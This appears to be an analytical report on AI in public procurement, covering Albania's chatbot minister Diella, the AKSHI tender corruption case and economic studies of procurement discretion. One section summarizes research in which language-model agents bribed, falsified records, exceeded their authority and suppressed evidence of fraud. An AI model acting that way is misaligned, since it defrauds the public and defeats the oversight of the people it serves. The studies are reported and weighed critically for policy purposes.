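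The gap between those two figures is suggestive but could be chance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). A follow-up gave stronger evidence. With the reporting line held constant, the response was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Five of the eight models in the main experiment responded to the chief executive's bonus and three did not, so an agency can test for this fault. In a tender, the equivalent sentence would state whether the system works for the minister or for the audit office.

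By August 2026, Albanian prosecutors had alleged that senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, rigged tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

The government does not control all of the configuration. The company that supplies the model chooses its training data and default behaviour, and decides when to replace it. An update could change the scores between two tenders even if the agency had changed nothing. The supplier can also withdraw the service, as OpenAI did with VIC. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, bids pass through them while they are supposed to be secret, and a supplier that is a large technology company may be bidding for state contracts itself. The agency cannot rely on the model to report changes in its own workings. An agency can protect itself by keeping a fixed copy of a model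 on its own machines, but then its own staff have all the access.

### Bids as text

The claim that AI officials cannot be corrupted is most plausible at the scoring stage, where no official has to give an opinion. Even there, the text in a bid can sway a language model, much as irrelevant features of CVs did in the hiring experiments.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites another measurement from job applications. Across 2,245 candidate profiles in 24 occupations, a model used as an evaluator favoured applications written by a model from its own family, regardless of quality, with a measured bias of 67 to 82 percent depending on the model. If the same bias affects the scoring of bids, a firm would benefit from knowing which model the ministry uses, and an official could help the firm by revealing it, without changing any scores. The evaluator would not flag this advantage, because its own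 bias creates it.

Tests can find a bias like this one if somebody thinks to look for it. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for biases that nobody had listed, and built a harder test of AI evaluators on that work. Even powerful models got more than half of it wrong. The researchers made the test difficult on purpose, so evaluators shouldn't be expected to fail as often on ordinary bids, but the result suggests that a short list of known biases is a weak basis for certifying an evaluator. The layout of the bid form may matter too, if the title of Cherep et al. (2026), *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, is correct.

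### After the ranking

Once the system has ranked the bids, the official who signs the award can help a friend by overruling it, but having to write down a reason makes that risky. Less conspicuously, the official can cancel the tender and start again or, if the model's scores vary from run to run, repeat the evaluation and keep the result they like. If the friend's bid comes first in 30 percent of runs, an official who can run the evaluation five times and file one result has an 83 percent chance of getting that outcome at least once. The model would have no information about the other runs, but a log would expose the repetition if it recorded every run and the official could not edit it.

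Whoever appoints the review body and sets its fees and deadlines can make it hard for losing firms to appeal, and the machine's authority may discourage them from trying. In the report that Arab News carried, Ganascia worried that people would treat Diella as perfect and feel unable to go against its decisions. A stored evaluation does give a losing firm something definite to challenge. It helps least in a case like A's, where the complaint is about the five-year rule, because rerunning the evaluation would exclude A again.

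The last opportunity comes after the contract is signed and the evaluator's work is over, when the ministry's project managers can agree to changes. In the version with 80 percent on price, A wins by 94 to 90. If B knows that a friendly manager will approve €1 million of extras later, it can bid €9 million instead of €10 million. Its price score rises to 100 and its total to 98, so it wins. The ministry still pays €10 million, but the file shows that the machine chose a bid that was as cheap as A's and better.

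An AI system could also monitor deliveries, though how well it did so would depend on the model. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated business in which some suppliers charged for the full quantity but sent only part of it. GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with such suppliers over the year. Claude Opus 4.6 requested a single quote from one of the suppliers that had shorted GPT-5.5 and never ordered from it. Counting boxes is also easier than judging whether a wall contains the agreed amount of steel. The system would have to rely on an inspector for that.

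### Language models in the role of officials

The discussion so far assumes that the machine itself would not take part in a corrupt exchange. That is reasonable for software that adds up points, but less safe for a language model with a role, a goal and someone to bargain with. Researchers have begun to test models in such positions.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) built simulated governments out of language models in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*. Each government had 21 to 28 agents playing institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, each with its own objectives and powers. The agents wrote out their actions, and a separate model worked out the consequences without introducing corrupt opportunities of its own. Another model then examined 28,112 passages of the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, favouritism and rigged contracts. The researchers tried six models under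 three constitutional templates, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which were not intended to portray real countries. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one passage that the judging model classed as core corruption, meaning a direct abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
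| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's project page illustrates falsified records with the line "Executing transfer. Logging as 'Maintenance Fee' to avoid suspicion." A charter of rules in the agents' memory reduced the abuses in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe ones.

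The researchers conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails under every structure. The evidence for the first part looks weaker than they suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst under the federal template, which has separated branches, an audit office and courts, so the results don't show that more formal checks produce less corruption. Most cells also contain only ten runs, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31 percent. On a sample of 200 passages, human raters agreed with 82 percent of the judging model's corruption flags, but the model missed about a quarter of the passages they considered corrupt. It is safer to conclude that corruption occurred in these simulations even though the agents had no bank accounts.

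In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents contribute tokens to a common pool and elect a manager who could punish and reward the others. When the manager earned no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made private offers, such as a reward for a vote. When the salary was five tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 began making them too. GPT-4o never did. Each condition had only five trials, but the change in those three models from no offers to some is clear.

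The researchers instructed every agent in that game to maximize its own earnings, so the greed came from the configuration rather than the models themselves. A ministry is unlikely to tell its system to enrich itself, but it might set a target for savings or speed, and *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) suggests that such a target could lead the system to break rules. Twelve models acting as procurement chatbots under environmental regulations frequently broke the rules when that saved money or when they came under social pressure. Stating the penalty could backfire by turning a legal duty into a cost to weigh against the savings.

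Agents may also trade favours they have no authority to offer. *Trilemma* (2026) had agents negotiate work assignments on behalf of employees and found 81 message threads in which one agent offered something in return. Some of these offers were figures of speech, but in other threads the agent worked out what it could promise in its employee's name, which its task did not authorise it to do.

Two other experiments bear on whether a model would raise the alarm about someone else's corruption. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, with ten pairs of requests. In one pair, a purchasing officer wants help writing the minutes of a supplier selection. One version mentions that a software supplier has offered the officer a weekend at a resort, and the other leaves this out. Across the ten pairs, the conflict of interest made no reliable difference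 to whether the model leaned towards helping or warning. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 more recent models in a scenario where an AI agent could suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. Most suppressed the evidence, though some resisted well. A government that relies on stored records to deter its officials from corruption therefore has a reason to keep those records where the AI agent cannot alter them.

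These are simulations. A system that only scores sealed bids, and has no way to send messages and no target to meet, would have few of the same opportunities. The claim that AI officials cannot be corrupted is therefore safest for a system with a very narrow job, and most people understand a minister's job to be broader than that.

### When published rules expose a favour

Supporters have a good answer to much of this. Unlike a conversation over coffee, a 60 percent weight or a five-year experience rule leaves a document that rivals, journalists and auditors can read. If the ministry fixes and publishes its rules before the bids arrive, an official who wants to favour a bidder has to write the favour into them in advance and in public. The die-roll experiments support this, since people were about five times as likely to be honest when they had to spell out the rule as when they turned a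 dial.

Published records also let outsiders look for patterns that no single tender would show. *Recurrent losers* (2026) studies cover bidding, in which firms submit bids meant to lose so that a chosen winner appears to face competition. It uses award and bidding records that the Philippine public works department publishes online. This kind of scrutiny depends much more on open records than on having an AI official.

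The answer holds only if the ministry publishes the choices that determined the result. Tender documents often include the criteria and weights, but may not include the training data, the model version, the full instructions or the number of runs. Outsiders must also be able to repeat the evaluation. Anyone can check that 60 percent of 90 plus 40 percent of 90 is 90, but checking whether B deserved its 90 for quality requires the bid and the model that scored it. Bids contain trade secrets that firms will want to protect.

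Openness also carries a risk. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that people who know an AI judge's characteristics can use that knowledge to manipulate its results. As a compromise, the ministry could deposit the model version and instructions with the audit office before the deadline and publish them after the award. This would prevent last-minute changes without letting bidders tailor their bids to the instructions. It would work best the first time, since every firm could study the instructions before the next tender.

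Publishing a rule also doesn't show whether it was written to favour a bidder. The requirement that bidders have built three hospital buildings in five years may be ordinary caution or a way to keep out firm A, and the wording is the same in both cases. Someone outside the ministry has to ask why the rule exists and have the power to remove it while firm A can still bid.

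## The record of Albania's AI minister, Diella

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where citizens apply for certificates and permits. AKSHI, the agency that runs the Albanian government's computer systems, launched it on 19 January 2025. The first version answered typed questions. A second version added speech and an animated woman in traditional dress, whose face and voice came from the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha has since sued over their use for a minister. According to DW, she says the contract she signed in December 2024 covered only the chatbot.

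AKSHI used OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than training its own, and wrote scripts to steer the conversation. When someone types that they need proof of a child's birth, the model identifies the service they want and writes a reply, and the script directs them to that service. The older part of e-Albania then processes the application and issues the certificate. The model might misunderstand the request and send someone to the wrong form, but it does not decide who is entitled to the certificate.

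The figures officials cite for Diella's output count inquiries, interactions and documents, not decisions. By the middle of 2025 the chatbot had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents. In September of that year Semini gave a figure of about one million "digital inquiries and documents", which combines questions with documents. The latest figures come from a video message in Diella's name, which 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covered on 17 November 2026. The message claimed three million interactions and help with 160,000 documents, or about one document for every 19 interactions, and gave the current version as 4.0. Diella helped people obtain these documents, but e-Albania issued them.

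### A minister without a ministry

In September 2025 Rama appointed the chatbot to his cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* described this as the first time a government had publicly appointed an AI system as a senior official. Semafor thought procurement might suit such a system because the work depends more on rules and cost analysis than on personal relationships, but said it was unclear what human oversight Diella would have.

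In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated decision-making, noted that Diella, unlike earlier AI candidates, would probably at least partly decide which firms won public contracts, rather than propose policies or monitor what voters wanted. The government had not published details of how the software would make these decisions.

A year later, the Spanish news agency EFE reported that Diella had no building, staff or budget of its own (published in the Uruguayan newspaper El País as *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). AKSHI still ran it. The president's decree had put Rama in charge of creating and operating the virtual minister, but according to EFE the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party took that question to the Constitutional Court.

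### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

Parliament first had a chance to question the arrangement on 18 September 2025, when it met to debate and vote on the new government. Members could not question Diella because its three-minute speech was a prerecorded video, shown on two large screens. Opposition members banged on their desks, the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

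In parliament, 82 members approved the cabinet without the usual debate between government and opposition. The opposition had disrupted the debate, but then demanded that the session be repeated, complaining that the governing Socialists had cancelled the discussion. Nobody had to explain to parliament how a chatbot would award a road contract. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, but parliament, the forum in this case, voted without asking the questions.

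Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, dismissed Diella as a propaganda fantasy and a cover for government theft. But as Semini noted at the time, the opposition did not explain how the government would use the system to hide corruption. Three months later, prosecutors gave the opposition much more specific grounds for criticism.

### The case against AKSHI's leaders

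On 16 December 2025, SPAK, Albania's special prosecution structure against corruption and organized crime, announced charges against eight people over tenders at AKSHI. Two of them were the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, who went under house arrest. The investigation had begun about a year earlier, months before Rama brought AKSHI's chatbot into the cabinet.

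AKSHI builds technology and also buys it, as the contracting authority for servers, maintenance and software across much of the government. It also holds sensitive data about Albanian citizens. The suspect tenders mainly concern server maintenance. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) summarized the accusation that the agency's two leaders worked with criminal intermediaries and parts of the police to control tenders and intimidate competitors.

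The Albanian news site Albeu reported the accusations in November 2026, in *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Prosecutors regard two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, as key figures, and accuse them of laundering money and of intimidating representatives of rival firms into withdrawing appeals so that favoured companies would win. They suspect Karçanaj and Delibashi of helping certain companies through criteria that the agency set unlawfully. They accuse Erion Ismaili, a former deputy director of the Tirana police, of unlawful competition through violence, and three more businessmen, Andis Papa, Gëzim Hoxha and Rogers Rryta, of money laundering. Prosecutors accuse all eight of belonging to a structured criminal group.

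In the gravest allegation, prosecutors suspect that kidnappers threatened a rival bidder, a technology entrepreneur, with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews reported this in its summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). 24 ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit*, a fuller summary of the same investigation, names him as Gerond Meçe and dates the abduction to August 2025, a month before Rama promised tenders free of corruption. OCCRP also reported that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes.

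Agasi and Beqiri escaped arrest in December 2025, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. Police caught Agasi on 26 August 2026 at the entrance to the port city of Durrës. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* reported that they also arrested a former police officer who was in the car with him, on suspicion of sheltering a fugitive. EFE reported that French authorities had detained another of the accused businessmen in July, and that investigators later found he owned a villa in France worth about €2.6 million. Myrta's *Ermal Beqiri* (2026) links Beqiri to property in France.

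After Agasi's arrest, the investigation widened from the award of AKSHI's tenders to suspected links with the police and SHISH, the Albanian intelligence service, according to Albeu's *Nga tenderët e AKSHI-t te komunikimet me SHISH-in, si u zgjerua hetimi* (2026). In September a court ordered house arrest for the head of SHISH and suspended her from office. Prosecutors were examining whether she had given Agasi information or other help while he was on the run.

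Agasi denies the accusations through his lawyer and says he did not have the role prosecutors attribute to him. Proto Thema reported in September 2026 that Karçanaj and Delibashi had also denied the charges.

No court has yet tried the case. Albanian prosecutors can charge suspects and ask a court for measures such as house arrest while still investigating. An indictment, which would send the case to trial, comes later. IntelliNews reported on 16 August 2026 that prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. By early November, Karçanaj no longer directed the agency and had to report regularly to SPAK. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* describes one of these visits as part of a continuing investigation. Its report on another visit in mid-November doesn't mention an indictment either.

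### Seven million euros or a billion

Reports of the case give very different sums of money. They mostly measure different things.

| Sum | When reported | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About €7.4 million | January 2026 | Tenders that prosecutors then described as manipulated |
| More than €40 million | April 2026 | Property, vehicles, cash and bank accounts seized from five suspects |
| 5.9 billion lek, about €59 million | September 2026 | Total budget of 19 procedures under investigation |
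| €750 million to €1.5 billion | Press estimates | Unclear, but probably much of AKSHI's spending over several years |

The best current total for the suspect tenders is Proto Thema's figure of 19 procedures with a combined budget of 5.9 billion lek. Proto Thema converts this to €59 million at 100 lek to the euro, but at the early September 2026 rate of about 92, it comes to €64 million. The loss would be the part of the price that competition would have removed, plus the cost of any work that suppliers did badly. It isn't the whole budget, because the government needed its servers maintained and would have paid for much of this work in honest tenders too.

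The January figure comes from Charter97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister*, which relayed a Washington Post report. The figure deserves caution because Charter97 also gives the director a name that no other account uses. The investigation at first covered about twelve procedures, and its expansion must explain part of the increase since then, but it can hardly explain all of it. If the first twelve were worth €7.4 million, they averaged about €600,000 each, and the seven added later would have to average more than €7 million. The two totals probably also differ in what they include.

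The €40 million in seized assets has no fixed relation to either total. Prosecutors seize assets so that suspects cannot sell or hide them before a trial, and a court may later order their return. Albeu's list includes villas, farmland, an olive grove, two private companies and a yacht called Skyfall. Even if a court found that all of these assets came from crime, some could have come from crimes unrelated to AKSHI.

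In an analysis carried by Tirana Times, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), an organization of journalists, found from suppliers' accounts that firms with AKSHI contracts tend to make very high net profits relative to their revenue. One would expect high profits where rivals stay away or face threats, but software companies can also earn them honestly, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. The profits are therefore a reason to examine the tenders, but they do not prove that anyone rigged them.

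### The builder and the machine

None of the charges concerns Diella itself, so they do not support the joke that the anti-corruption minister turned out to be corrupt. IntelliNews reported that the tenders under suspicion do not include Diella's development, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used the platform for irregularities.

The case still weakens Rama's promise. AKSHI wrote the scripts that steer Diella and controls who can change them. If prosecutors are right, the agency's two most senior officials were already setting unlawful criteria to help favoured companies. If Diella had really taken over every public tender in September 2025, those officials would have run the agency that configured and operated it, and its lack of interests of its own would not have hindered them. The agency also comes under the prime minister's authority, so putting it in charge of tenders would hardly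 have removed them from politicians' control.

A conviction would show that this builder had been compromised. Even if the court acquitted the people involved, the system would depend just as much on the honesty of whoever held their jobs next.

An AI that scored the bids perfectly would not have prevented either of the methods that prosecutors describe in the 19 procedures. They say the officials set unlawful criteria, which happens before any bids arrive, and that rivals faced pressure to withdraw their appeals, which happens after the bids are ranked.

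A program with the broader task of monitoring all of AKSHI's tenders might have flagged a firm that filed more than a dozen appeals and then withdrew them, a pattern visible in procurement records without any knowledge of a kidnapping. The warning's usefulness would have depended largely on who received it, since a message to AKSHI's management would have gone to two of the people whom prosecutors now accuse. SPAK built its case with older methods, including intercepted communications, financial records and the testimony of a former deputy director of the agency.

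If the account of Meçe's abduction is true, it suggests that his appeals were a real obstacle. Few people would risk a kidnapping charge to stop a complaint that the review body was going to reject anyway. In the bargain described earlier, an appeal makes the official less able to deliver the contract and raises the chance of punishment. Protecting firms that appeal might therefore reduce this sort of corruption as much as a better way of scoring bids would, and Albania could do it without AI.

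The case cannot show how well an AI evaluator would perform. For that, Albania would have to have used one.

### Fourteen months without a known tender

In September 2026, almost a year after Diella's appointment, BIRN looked into Diella's role in public tenders and found that it was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. EFE's anniversary report, published by ABC Color as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), repeated both findings.

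A technical specification lists what a system must do, what data it will use and how it must connect to other systems. It normally comes before anyone builds or buys the software. A careful government would then test the software on old tenders, compare its rankings with those of experts, check for the biases that researchers have found in other models, and run it alongside human committees before letting it influence an award. By Kashta's description, Albania was near the start of this process. Jakes had said in January 2026 that the work on bids was coming soon, so eight months later it was still some way off.

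If courts establish which of the suspect tenders officials rigged, developers could use the tenders to test a program. They could give it only the tender documents and see whether it picks out the unlawful criteria.

The government's timetable fits Kashta's account. Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister of economy and innovation, said in September 2026 that she aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. She spoke at the signing of an agreement with UNOPS, the UN office that manages projects and purchasing. UNOPS will give the state's central purchasing body six months of technical help. If Ibrahimaj meets her target, the software will arrive about two years after Rama's announcement.

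On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralized procurement, and Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Gjoni was not yet in operation, but Rama said it would soon join Diella and work on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documentation, and work on the new system was only beginning.

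These are sensible tasks, but much smaller than the original job of managing and awarding every public tender. A risk analysis can flag a suspicious bid and a drafting tool can save staff time, but people would still choose the winner.

No report up to mid-November 2026 identifies a tender that Diella evaluated or awarded, and neither does the tally in its own video. AKSHI may have tried the system privately on real bids, which is hard to rule out because of the secrecy around the project. But the government announced Diella's "pregnancy" with 83 digital assistants, so it would probably have announced its first corruption-free tender too.

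At the November presentation, Rama also said that, contrary to the talk when his government first proposed the idea, the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen" (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). He promised that anyone with concerns would be able to follow it and check it manually. He expects losing firms to inspect every page at first, then gradually come to believe that the winners deserved to win.

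This plan is better than the one from 2025 because a firm that can read the whole file has a chance of finding a mistake, or a favour, and taking it to the review body. But the plan again relies on people whom the machine was supposed to make unnecessary, and they need protection, since a bidder who was afraid to use the file would gain little from access to it.

Another part of the plan would give AKSHI more power over bidders. Rama said that firms would no longer have to collect documents for each bid, because Diella would manage each firm's information in a virtual file. This should save firms much work, and it would remove an easy excuse for excluding a rival, since a committee could no longer claim that a certificate was missing. However, a false entry could put a firm at a disadvantage in every tender it entered. As long as AKSHI runs Diella, the honesty of its staff would matter to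 every company that bids for public work in Albania, including those that have never sold the agency anything.

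## Whether taking discretion from officials reduces corruption

No AI minister is known to have awarded a tender, so the best evidence on the incorruptibility claim comes from older reforms that changed how much freedom officials had. The claim assumes that officials with fewer choices have less to offer in return for a bribe. Economists have tested this with contract records from several countries, and the results support it only in part. The results also help with the harder problem of separating the effect of an AI evaluator from the effects of other changes. A government that brings one in would probably publish more and check more at the same time, and it could easily credit the AI with improvements that came from the publicity or the checks.

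### When Hungary let buyers invite their own bidders

Until 2011 Hungarian public bodies awarded more than two-thirds of their contracts through open auctions. A new procurement act then let them choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least three and expected the contract to cost less than 25 million forint, about $90,000. In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) studied about 51,000 contracts for goods and services from 2009 to 2014, matching them to the winners' financial accounts and to a record of which firms had politicians among their representatives. The share of contracts awarded by invitation rose from 3.5 percent before the reform to more than half afterwards.

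The contracting authority sets the expected value itself. After the reform, a large cluster of contracts appeared just under the 25 million forint limit, and contracts just above it became scarcer. Some officials evidently reduced their purchases or their estimates to avoid an auction.

This makes it misleading to compare contracts just below the limit with those just above it. Prices, measured against the official estimate, were 9 percent higher just below the limit, and the winning firms were about 32 percent less productive. But officials who wanted to choose their supplier had moved their contracts below the limit, so the two sets of contracts came from different kinds of officials. And if an official had lowered the estimate to get under the limit, the price would look high against that estimate even if the goods cost no more than usual.

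Szucs dealt with this by comparing how open auctions far above the limit and close to it had changed since before the reform. Few officials avoided auctions far above the limit, because they would have had to shrink the contract a great deal. Many did so closer to the limit, which changed the mix of officials still holding auctions there. Comparing the two changes let him estimate how much of the gap came from differences between the officials who chose each procedure. With that removed, discretion raised prices by 8 percent and lowered the winners' productivity by 12 percent. A second method, which relied on stronger assumptions, gave 6 and 10 percent. Only about a third of the raw productivity gap was therefore an effect of the invitational procedure itself, and the rest reflected which officials had chosen it.

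Higher prices alone don't prove favouritism, since a careless official also overpays. Szucs's evidence for favouritism is his estimate that officials would sacrifice 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to get discretion when a politically connected firm was bidding than when none was. In the published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), he found that the invitational procedure benefited firms tied to the party in central government. In tenders with at least one top-500 participant, firms connected to the right, which had governed since 2010, won 16 percent of the invitational contracts and 7.8 percent of the others. For firms connected to the left, the shares were 2.8 and 2.5 percent, a contrast that is hard to explain by carelessness.

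So the basic premise of the incorruptibility claim holds in Hungary, though the sums are modest. Szucs estimated that the reform moved about 2 percent of total contract value from taxpayers to firms. In his simulations, the best limit was around 6 million forint rather than zero, because the officials who most want discretion shrink their contracts to fit under a low limit, and less money then goes to their unproductive suppliers. The study leaves out construction, where the largest bribes are likely to be, and it measures the productivity of the winning firms rather than the quality of their work.

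If an AI evaluator scored only tenders above a certain value, officials who disliked it could set the value of their tenders just below that threshold, as the Hungarian officials did to avoid auctions. The tenders it scored might then look very clean because the corrupt ones had been kept below the threshold.

Newer research on Czech construction contracts gives the premise less support. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined changes in 2012 and 2016 to the contract values below which lenient rules apply. Tighter limits on discretion lowered final prices, but not in contracts that politically connected firms won. Those are the contracts a reform against favouritism most needs to affect. Officials may have favoured these firms through the specifications or scoring weights instead, which procedural rules do not restrict, but the price results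 cannot confirm that.

Outside oversight may do better. *The cost of favoritism in public procurement* (2024), which also uses Czech data, found that favouritism towards connected firms raised contract prices by 6 percent of the estimated cost without improving quality. The effect was weaker in projects partly funded by the European Union, which were also supervised by a higher level of government. Favouritism added 0.36 percent to total Czech procurement spending, which suggests that an honest evaluator would not transform a country's budget.

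### Waste that nobody profits from

An official can also overpay without gaining from it. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, studied Italian public bodies that bought standardized goods. They called waste active when the decision-maker benefits from it and passive when nobody in the office does. Bribery is the standard case of active waste. Passive waste can come from red tape, or from an official who doesn't know the going price or has no reason to look for it.

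Prices alone cannot show whether an official overpays because of corruption or incompetence, so Bandiera and colleagues used a national purchasing agency, Consip, which negotiated deals that public bodies could join. Suppose two officials each pay €150 for a chair that the agency offers at €100. One gets a kickback from his supplier and would lose it by switching, so he has a reason to refuse the agency's offer. The other overpays because he is bad at buying, and should welcome it. Whether officials take the agency's offer or use their own suppliers is therefore some evidence of their motives.

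By this reasoning, passive waste made up 83 percent of the estimated waste. Public bodies that bought through the agency saved 28 percent on average.

This finding counts against rigid rules, and to some extent against the incorruptibility claim. If €100 of waste contains €17 of active waste, an evaluator that ended every corrupt deal could save at most €17. Rules against discretion bring extra forms, longer delays and good suppliers who give up. If these raised passive waste by a little over a fifth, they would cancel the whole saving. A rule also binds the competent official who would have used her discretion well. She may know from earlier contracts that the cheapest bidder always delivers late, but if the published criteria don't cover lateness, she has to hire the firm again. *Discretion and public procurement outcomes in Europe* (Hoekman and Tas, 2024) cites recent theory that limiting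 discretion may raise the average cost of procurement.

The Italian result probably can't be applied to Albanian roads. Everyone can look up the price of a standard chair, so a corrupt official would do better to take bribes on something whose price is harder to compare. The method also assumes that a bribed official loses the bribe by switching to the agency. If the agency were corrupt, the switch would reveal much less.

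The findings from Hungary and Italy are compatible. Szucs measured what happened when officials gained discretion, while Bandiera and colleagues measured why officials overpaid. Both can be right if discretion does some harm through favouritism but ignorance does more. In that case, the most valuable software might be a simple program that tells an honest buyer what other offices paid for the same thing and leaves the decision to her.

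### Electronic tendering in India and Indonesia

Electronic procurement is closer to what Albania promised, because a website replaces meetings with officials. In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016), Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues studied its spread through a rural road programme in India and the public works ministry in Indonesia.

In a sample of 188 road contracts from Uttar Pradesh under India's paper system, 155 attracted a single bidder. Officials disqualified at least one bidder on technical grounds in 24 others, and each time only one firm remained. Officials then had no prices to compare, so the rule that the cheapest qualified bid wins did not protect the public. Contractors also reported physical intimidation, altered bids and documents that officials had lost on purpose.

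Nine of the 27 Indian states and territories in the data had adopted electronic tendering by August 2009. Firms could find tenders in an online database and upload their bids. Officials could not see the bidders' names or open the price bids until they had finished the technical check. The rule for choosing the winner stayed the same.

Lewis-Faupel and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing the change in places that adopted the system with the change over the same years in places that had not yet adopted it, a method economists call difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of fixed differences between states, such as terrain, and of shocks that hit all of them, such as a rise in the price of asphalt. The estimate would be wrong if the adopting states were already improving faster, which is a real concern because the first to adopt was Andhra Pradesh, one of India's leaders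 in technology. The researchers found no sign that adoption coincided with a change in the states' road budgets or in the number of contracts, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

They found no clear fall in prices. In India they could rule out a reduction of more than 2.7 percent. The Indonesian estimates were less precise, and for building works a fall of up to 14.1 percent remained possible.

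Quality did improve under electronic tendering in India, where independent inspectors gave roads grades about 12 percent higher. The programme used retired engineers from other states as inspectors and assigned them to roads at random, so a contractor could not easily pick a friendly one. In Indonesia, the share of construction projects finished on time rose from 5 to 20 percent, but Indian roads were as late as before.

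The gains seem to have come largely from different firms winning. In both countries the winner more often came from outside the region, and in India the new winners tended to be contractors with better records. An official at a counter can turn away an unwelcome firm by saying he has run out of tender documents, but a website gives them to anybody who asks, and a local cartel cannot physically block access to it. This supports what Rama said about servers, but the improvement came from letting firms compete, and the software did not judge which bid was best.

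Lewis-Faupel and colleagues point out that national guidelines largely fixed the road specifications in the Indian programme, so an official who could no longer turn firms away also could not easily rewrite the requirements to suit a friend. Most ministries leave officials that option, and one that designs its own hospital wing might see a smaller benefit.

Indonesia's move to online tendering makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of automation from that of publicity. Before the move, each office went through a phase in which officials still handled tenders on paper but posted all the bids and the winner on the internet afterwards. The public could see the same data on the same platform in both phases, so any improvement after the move came from the electronic handling. Firms still had to submit their final bids on paper after the move, so full automation might have done more.

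### Audits by lottery in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Ten to fifteen auditors spent one or two weeks in each town, checking the accounts and looking for the schools and medicines the accounts described. The comptroller published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the federal police and the local council.

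*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares towns on their first audit with towns that had been audited before, since the lottery picked some towns more than once. The lottery had chosen both groups, so the earlier audit should be the only systematic difference between them. Corruption was 8 percent lower in the towns with an earlier audit, and those towns were 20 percent more likely to face later legal action. In towns with local media, each additional audit of a neighbour reduced the town's own corruption by 7.5 percent.

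In a sample of the reports, 30 percent of the audited money had been diverted, so an 8 percent reduction would still leave more than 27 percent diverted. But the comparison may understate the whole programme's effect, because towns on their first audit also knew that the lottery might pick them, and that knowledge may already have restrained them.

Avis and colleagues then asked whether mayors had changed their behaviour because they feared losing the next election or because they feared prosecution and disgrace. Using a model of mayors' choices, they attributed 94 percent of the fall in corruption to the second. The model also implies that making these non-electoral penalties 5 percent heavier would cut corruption by about 20 percent, while raising the chance that voters detect it by 5 percentage points would cut it by 9 percent among first-term mayors and 1 percent among second-term mayors.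 These simulations depend heavily on the model, and a 20 percent fall from 5 percent heavier penalties seems optimistic. The exact numbers are less believable than the broader finding that mayors appear to have cared more about prosecutors than about voters.

Two experiments that Avis and colleagues summarize varied the risk of an audit. In May 2009 the Brazilian comptroller told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local procurement processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. In Olken's experiment in Indonesian villages, 24 percent of the money officials reported spending on a building project was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by 8 percentage points.

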